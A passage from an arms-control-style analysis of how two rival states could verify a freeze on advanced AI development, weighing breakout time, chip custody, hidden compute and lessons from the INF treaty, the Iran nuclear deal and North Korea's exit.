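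The right to inspect ended in May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates American concerns about Russian violations to at least 2013. The US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The US withdrew in 2019. The inspectors had confirmed the destruction of the old missiles, but their 1988 baseline was little help with a missile developed decades later. An AI baseline would go out of date much faster, so inspections would have to last as long as the freeze.

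A treaty can require continued inspections, but a government can still end them. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of another nuclear treaty, New START, a year after invading Ukraine. The other side would at least notice such a suspension.

### Building trust in small steps

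Kydd's theory of reassurance suggests why the earlier Soviet steps might have mattered. A state that fears exploitation can begin with a concession small enough to survive if the other side gives nothing back, then make larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Each concession must still give up enough that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to make it. Kydd interprets the Soviet concessions of the late 1980s as signals of this kind. They included Mikhail Gorbachev's December 1988 announcement that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops.

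A and B could exchange chip counts in the first quarter, run a joint test in the second and put meters on one data centre each in the third. If B failed to respond at any step, A would have revealed only that step's information without getting anything back.

How much A can infer from B's response depends on how differently sincere and insincere states behave. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B is sincere. A sincere B would match each step 90 percent of the time, and an insincere B 60 percent. After one matched step, A should raise its estimate to 60 percent, and after five, to 88 percent. But if each step requires so little sacrifice that an insincere B would match it 85 percent of the time, five matched steps should raise A's estimate only to 57 percent.

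Even these figures hold only if each step is an independent test. An insincere B that had decided to wait for the trigger would match all five steps, so A would learn little from the repetition.

### Can a cheat open only what it doesn't need?

B could open ten old data centres while preparing its breakout in an eleventh. A dishonest state would lose no more secrets by opening the ten than an honest one would, and it might gain two years of trust.

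One remedy is to let A choose what to inspect. If B declares 20 sites and A picks five at random each quarter, a site with forbidden work has a 25 percent chance of being inspected in any given quarter and an 82 percent chance of being inspected at least once over six quarters. If B picks the five, it can leave that site out every time.

A should also ask for access to the things B would most need for a breakout, such as its leading developer. B would then have to do the forbidden work under observation or move its best researchers and many of its chips elsewhere, which resident evaluators might notice. Even an honest B would lose secrets by opening the developer, but a dishonest B would also lose some of its chance to cheat.

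That extra cost may still not reveal whether B is sincere. In Patell and Guest's game, an insincere state would pay up to 130 to be trusted and a sincere one only 30. If opening up cut the insincere state's chance of winning the prize to 20 percent, it would still pay up to 50, more than the sincere state would. A would still be unsure of B's intentions, but B would have much less to gain from a breach.

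Both remedies depend on A knowing where to look. The random draw covers only sites B has declared, so A would also have to compare B's declarations with chipmakers' sales records and investigate any missing chips.

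## Testing the devices against a state determined to break out

A might trace the missing chips, find B already using them for forbidden research, and discover that B doesn't care who knows. The calculations so far mostly depend on B weighing the prize against a penalty, but a determined state, in the sense used here, will accept any loss of money or reputation. Russia, for example, continued its war after losing the use of about $300 billion. A determined state may think the prize outweighs anything others could take away, or it may believe that its rival is about to break out and that coming second would be worse than any sanction.

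If B is determined to break out, it will forfeit a $20 billion deposit and carry on, so larger penalties don't help. A device helps only if it slows B down, exposes B in time for others to act, or takes away what B needs to continue.

Few governments are likely to be this determined, and a device that fails the test may still deter a more cautious government from cheating. But a government is most likely to become this determined when its commitment is triggered.

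### Breakout time against response time

To pass, an agreement has to keep B's breakout time longer than the time others need to notice that something is wrong, agree on what it means and respond. If B breaks out openly, the others can skip only the first step.

The right response depends on what the others want. If A only wants to avoid being overtaken, it can restart its own research, perhaps within days. If the freeze exists to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, A has to stop B, which will usually take much longer. The examples below assume that A has to stop B.

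Suppose the forbidden system takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. B has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. In practice a training run achieves about 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second, so the run takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

| Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 300,000 chips |
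|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | About 290 days | About 96 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, after a tenfold gain in efficiency | About 29 days | About 10 days |

If detection and response take 180 days, the others can stop a training run that takes 290 days but not one that takes 29. Better training methods could shorten B's run that much in two years, so the treaty could fail even if it kept B to exactly the same number of chips.

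The same formula gives the largest cluster that others could discover late and still stop in time. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes 180 days on about 160,000 chips, so a larger cluster would finish before they could stop it. The limit falls to 16,000 chips after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and to 1,600 after a hundredfold gain. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold gain would take about two years. A freeze on AI-run research should slow these gains, but people would presumably keep finding better methods.

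A and B's freeze covers research in general as well as single training runs. At the trigger, B needs seven weeks to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the pace of research is proportional to the number of chips, B would have to lose 73 percent of its computing power on the first day for catching up to take 180 days (nearly 26 weeks).

### Choosing the limit by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, just before Trump and Xi met in Washington, would use breakout time to decide where AI development has to stop. The limit would be set far enough below dangerous AI that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get there from the limit. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Most drafts instead set the limit at a level of capability or computing power that seems safe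 in itself.

The margin is this wide mainly because AI models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will take less time than the fifth before it. The owner of a model that is harmless on its own may be only a few months from having a dangerous one. These forecasts are also very uncertain. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. One year is meant to be enough for slow institutions to react.

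The limit would also change. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers could order the newest permitted models destroyed or reduce the number of chips any one owner may hold. Chips and models can partly substitute for each other, since a stronger model with fewer chips may leave the same breakout time as a weaker model with more chips.

The author thought in September that full self-improvement was only one to two years away, so a margin of two to three years would require reversing some AI progress. The proposal therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This is much harder to ask for than a deferred promise, and nobody can yet prove that the last copy of a set of weights is gone.

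By the same reasoning, B's catch-up time of 8 × (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the share of research that AI does, exceeds 180 days only if *s* is below about 26 percent. AI already does perhaps half the research when A and B sign, so any trigger they could still choose would fail the test unless other devices slowed B down or helped A respond faster.

### How much hardware can others find?

The 180 days also assume that somebody finds the site at all. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control, and divide the work into three problems:

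1. Preventing forbidden work at monitored sites.
2. Making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites.
3. Finding the chips that already exist outside them.

They think governments could solve the first two problems with known methods. If monitoring proved inadequate, the operator of a monitored site could cut its power, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. The third problem has no such fallback, because nobody can cut power to a site they don't know about.

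Their figures come from Epoch AI, which had located the facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had looked only for large and visible facilities. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

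One state almost certainly doesn't hold all of the missing million. If it did, it could finish the 10<sup>27</sup> run in 29 days.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites, because they resemble ordinary commercial buildings and there are far more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

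They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As the computing needed for a violation falls, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones get more expensive but still work, while finding hidden sites stops working. In the earlier example, a sixteenfold gain in efficiency would cut the largest tolerable hidden cluster from 160,000 chips to 10,000, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. With efficiency tripling every year, that gain would take about two and a half years.

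Existing proposals set very different ceilings on training. The table shows how quickly a site with 10,000 H100s could reach each one.

| Ceiling on one training run | Proposals that use it | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Scher and colleagues | About 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | One other | About 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Two others | About 8 years |

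A state can more easily break a low ceiling from a site too small to find. A low ceiling may still be safer, because a state that has broken it could be far from a dangerous system, while one that reaches 10<sup>27</sup> may already have one. The breakout calculation therefore has to use the amount of computing that makes a system dangerous, which nobody knows, rather than the treaty's ceiling.

Tracking new chips would keep a hidden stock from growing, and the stock would slowly wear out. But if a state hid 100,000 chips and lost 20,000 of them in a year while efficiency tripled, the remaining 80,000 could do as much as 240,000 could have done at the start.

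Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also leave open how others should respond to a violation. This matters because their fallback, cutting the power, works while inspectors have access and the local authorities cooperate, but a government that has decided to break out can remove the inspectors and keep the power on.

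### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the fullest attempt so far to build an agreement around breakout time, which in a nuclear programme is the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put Iran's at two to three months when the deal was signed, and the negotiators wanted to extend it to at least a year.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the IAEA put them under seal. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants and monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If Iran objected to a request to visit an undeclared site, the two sides had at most 24 days to settle the dispute. Detection would take about a month and breakout about a year, so the deal passed the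 test comfortably.

The United States, which the inspections didn't cover, was the first to leave the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the additional inspections, and in April it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. By June 2024 its stockpile was still growing and several inspectors remained barred, according to UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024).

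| Period | Iran's breakout time | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months | Declared nuclear sites |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | About a year | Declared sites, mines and centrifuge workshops |
| July 2024 | 1 to 2 weeks, according to the US secretary of state | Declared sites, with fewer inspectors |
| Since June 2025 | Unknown | Undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant, at times |

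Removing the uranium and the centrifuges gave other governments years of warning, because Iran rebuilt its capacity gradually and mostly in view of inspectors. Those governments didn't use the time to agree on a response, and a long breakout time only helps if someone is willing to act before it runs out.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

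Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the time of the strikes. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said Iran could build as many as ten bombs with this (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) repeats the estimate). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says this uranium likely survived. Bombing could destroy large plants at known locations, but it left portable material that inspectors could no longer count. AI chips are also portable, and model weights are much more so.

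The deal's automatic penalty, the "snapback" of UN sanctions, took effect in September 2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), it restored six resolutions, which require Iran to stop all enrichment. The procedure worked as designed, but Iran had already lived under renewed American sanctions for seven years and had just been through a war. It declared void an agreement on resuming inspections that had been reached in Cairo that month. The penalty didn't bring the inspectors back, and may have made their return less likely.

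A longer war began with American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), Washington and Tehran signed a preliminary deal in June. They soon disagreed about what it meant for inspections. Grossi signalled that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal (AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)). Former officials warned that accounting for the uranium after such a long gap would be a "heavy slog" (Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*).

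In September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the vote, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act. Iran denies any breach and blames the attacks for the loss of access (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)).

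The four Western powers told the board on November 19 that the agency had been unable to track the stockpile for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). Iran argued that anything inspectors learned could reach the United States and help it plan more attacks (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). This is the security requirement that Coe and Vaynman describe, and two rounds of bombing make it hard to dismiss.

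Iran has also ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, a step that did much to lengthen its breakout time in 2015. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said again in November that none would leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On December 7, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had no IAEA inspectors and that its leader had not authorised talks, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Eslami expects Iranian expertise to be enough to rebuild the damaged sites.

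The AI problem is harder for two reasons. First, AI speeds up AI research, so breakout time may shrink while a state is breaking out. Enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment in this way. Second, A and B will already own most of the chips they would need, whereas Iran had no bombs when it signed.

### North Korea's exit

A state can also leave an agreement by using its withdrawal clause. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only one day of its notice period remained.

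When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Security Council expressed concern but imposed no penalty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years later. Other governments knew it was probably building one during those years, but it could have shelled Seoul in response to an attack, and lesser sanctions didn't stop it.

Iran may now follow. The head of its parliament's national security committee said in November that parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the treaty as soon as the leadership decided to, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. A deferred AI commitment with a similar withdrawal clause would let B turn a breach into a lawful withdrawal. Three months' notice is longer than the seven weeks B needs at the trigger, so the clause would help A only if B remained under every restriction until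 the notice expired.

### Each device after an open breach

The next table shows how a public promise and the four devices perform in the test, assuming that B breaks the freeze openly at the trigger, that each device works from the first day, and that B would otherwise need seven weeks to catch up.

| Device | What B still has | Time B needs | What defeats the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Everything | 7 weeks | Willingness to take the blame |
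| Custody of half of B's chips | Half its chips | 14 weeks | Hosts that hesitate, or chips B never declared |
| Custody of 90 percent of B's chips | A tenth of its chips | 70 weeks | The same |
| Custody of model weights | Usually its own copy | 7 weeks | A second copy |
| Ban on chip sales | All the chips it has bought | Less than a day over 7 weeks | The short breakout time |
| Joint site with half of B's chips | Half its chips | 14 weeks | A substitute site, or A's reluctance to stop its own work |
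| Expiring permissions, two years after modified chips go on sale | Old chips, 15 to 60 percent of the total | 12 to 47 weeks | Retained old chips, or enclosures that B can open quickly |
| Early transparency | Everything | 7 weeks | Expelled inspectors, undeclared sites or outdated information |

If detection and response take 26 weeks, only two of the arrangements in the table can pass: custody of 90 percent of B's chips, and expiring permissions in a fleet that has grown so quickly that few of its chips are old. No government is close to accepting either.

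The effects also last for different lengths of time. Chips that a host has destroyed are gone until B can buy more, and B might need two and a half years to replace a joint site. The permissions restrain B only until its engineers open enough enclosures. Knowledge of B's chip stock starts to go out of date on the day inspectors leave.

Early transparency doesn't slow B, but it is the only device that mainly shortens the time others need to react. With a baseline, A can notice a change sooner, and governments that have seen the same figures should need less time to agree on what it means.

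### One package through the same test

Suppose A and B combine the devices, and that B's declared computing power at the trigger is 100 units.

| Where B's computing power is | Units | What should happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| In several host countries | 35 | The hosts cut the power |
| At a joint site | 25 | A withholds its part of the key |
| At home, in chips with expiring permissions | 30 | The permissions lapse |
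| At home, in old chips | 10 | Nothing |
| Undeclared | Another 10 | Nothing |

Catching up takes 700 unit-weeks of work, or seven weeks with 100 units. If all three layers hold, B is left with 20 units and needs 35 weeks. Early transparency has cut the time for detection and response from 26 weeks to 12: four to notice, two to agree and six to act.

| What goes wrong | Units B can use | Time B needs | Result against 12 weeks |
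|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 35 weeks | Passes |
| The joint site keeps running | 45 | About 16 weeks | Passes |
| B defeats the permissions | 50 | 14 weeks | Passes |
| The hosts don't act | 55 | About 13 weeks | Passes narrowly |
| Any two layers fail | 75 to 85 | 8 to 9 weeks | Fails |
| All three fail | 110 | About 6 weeks | Fails |

The package still works if any one layer fails, but not if any two do. Without early transparency, the others would need 26 weeks, and a single failure would defeat the package. If each layer had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the package would work about 90 percent of the time with early transparency and 51 percent without it.

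Those chances are probably too optimistic, because the same event could break several layers. If B threatened war over its property abroad, the hosts might keep its chips running, and A might decide not to withhold the key. If all three layers always failed together, the package would hold only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single layer.

The result also depends on how long each permission lasts. With monthly permissions, the locked chips would keep working for up to a month after the breach. If the hosts also failed to act, B would need only about ten weeks instead of 13. Weekly permissions would raise that to just over 12 weeks, but an honest state would then have only a week to fix any fault in the signing system, so the package would also need generous fallback rules for hospitals and banks.

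If B breaches in secret, it can't use the hosted, shared or locked chips for forbidden work without somebody noticing, so it has to rely on its old and undeclared ones. With those, it again needs 35 weeks to break out. The others need eight of those weeks to agree and act, which leaves them 27 to notice the breach.

Two changes would defeat the package even if every layer worked. With 30 undeclared units instead of ten, B would need 17.5 weeks, and any single failure would then be enough to defeat the package. If better methods let B do the same research with a third of the computing, its 35 weeks would shrink to just under 12. Methods that improved threefold each year would reach that point in one year. The drafters would have to keep tightening the package during the freeze, and each revision would need the consent of a government that might be losing interest in the agreement.

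Even when the package passes, B still has its old and undeclared chips after 12 weeks. Somebody has to stop B from using them, and sanctions won't make a determined state give them up.

### Can any set of devices be enough?

Patell and Guest are more hopeful. They think the United States might make its promises of restraint credible by combining a large policy effort with technical breakthroughs, even if everyone were certain that it would gain powerful AI first.

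The best argument for layering is that even if B would accept any sanction in return for the prize, it gains nothing from a breakout that others stop halfway. If it has to open thousands of enclosures, replace a joint site and overcome several hosts within three months, it may conclude that it can't win. The agreement would then hold even if each layer had known weaknesses, because B couldn't be sure of exploiting them all in time.

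That argument depends on hardware that mostly doesn't exist and on transfers of control that governments have shown no sign of accepting. None of the layers constrains chips that nobody has found.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence now, before AI can automate AI research, rather than wait for a trigger. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Several existing models were trained with more operations than the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

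Their strongest argument is that waiting could make monitoring much harder. Monitoring is feasible now because dangerous AI still seems to require large numbers of specialised chips from a handful of factories. They expect a longer delay to bring feedback loops in research, wider distribution of hardware and more suppliers, any of which could have this effect. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that later advances could weaken it. The calculations above support them, because while A and B wait for the trigger, the breakout time gets shorter and the largest cluster they can safely miss gets smaller.

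They admit that the political will for such a halt doesn't exist. It would also mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and exposing secrets to inspectors. A halt in one country would achieve little, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. Nor does an early halt remove the problem of a determined state, because their plan still depends on the threat of force as a last resort.

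A third group would rely on that threat from the start. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first covertly and with cyberattacks, then by attacking data centres if those failed. They believe the major powers are already in roughly this position.

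This approach is attractive because it doesn't require trust, a custodian or the consent of the state it restrains. The rival has the strongest motive to act, and even a determined owner can't use a data centre that has been destroyed. The approach also identifies who will stop B once the time runs out, which the other two approaches tend to leave until last.

But the threat has to pass the same test. A can't attack a site it hasn't found, and the strikes on Iran show that an attack can destroy the known plants and end the inspections that kept track of everything else. Unlike Iran, B may also have nuclear weapons, and A might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over a research programme with uncertain results, as others hesitated to attack North Korea when it had much less to threaten them with. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely states are to start such a preventive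 war, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who rate it most likely.

They also object that some advocates of deterrence dismiss reassurance too quickly. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), without considering whether a state could earn that trust by showing restraint.

The three groups' plans need much of the same preparation, including a count of the world's chips, tracking of new ones and some way to find hidden sites. But the groups would use the results in ways that conflict. A list of data centres that lets inspectors check for forbidden work would also help an attacker choose targets. The more A relies on threats of attack, the more reason B has to refuse the inspections that the other devices depend on.
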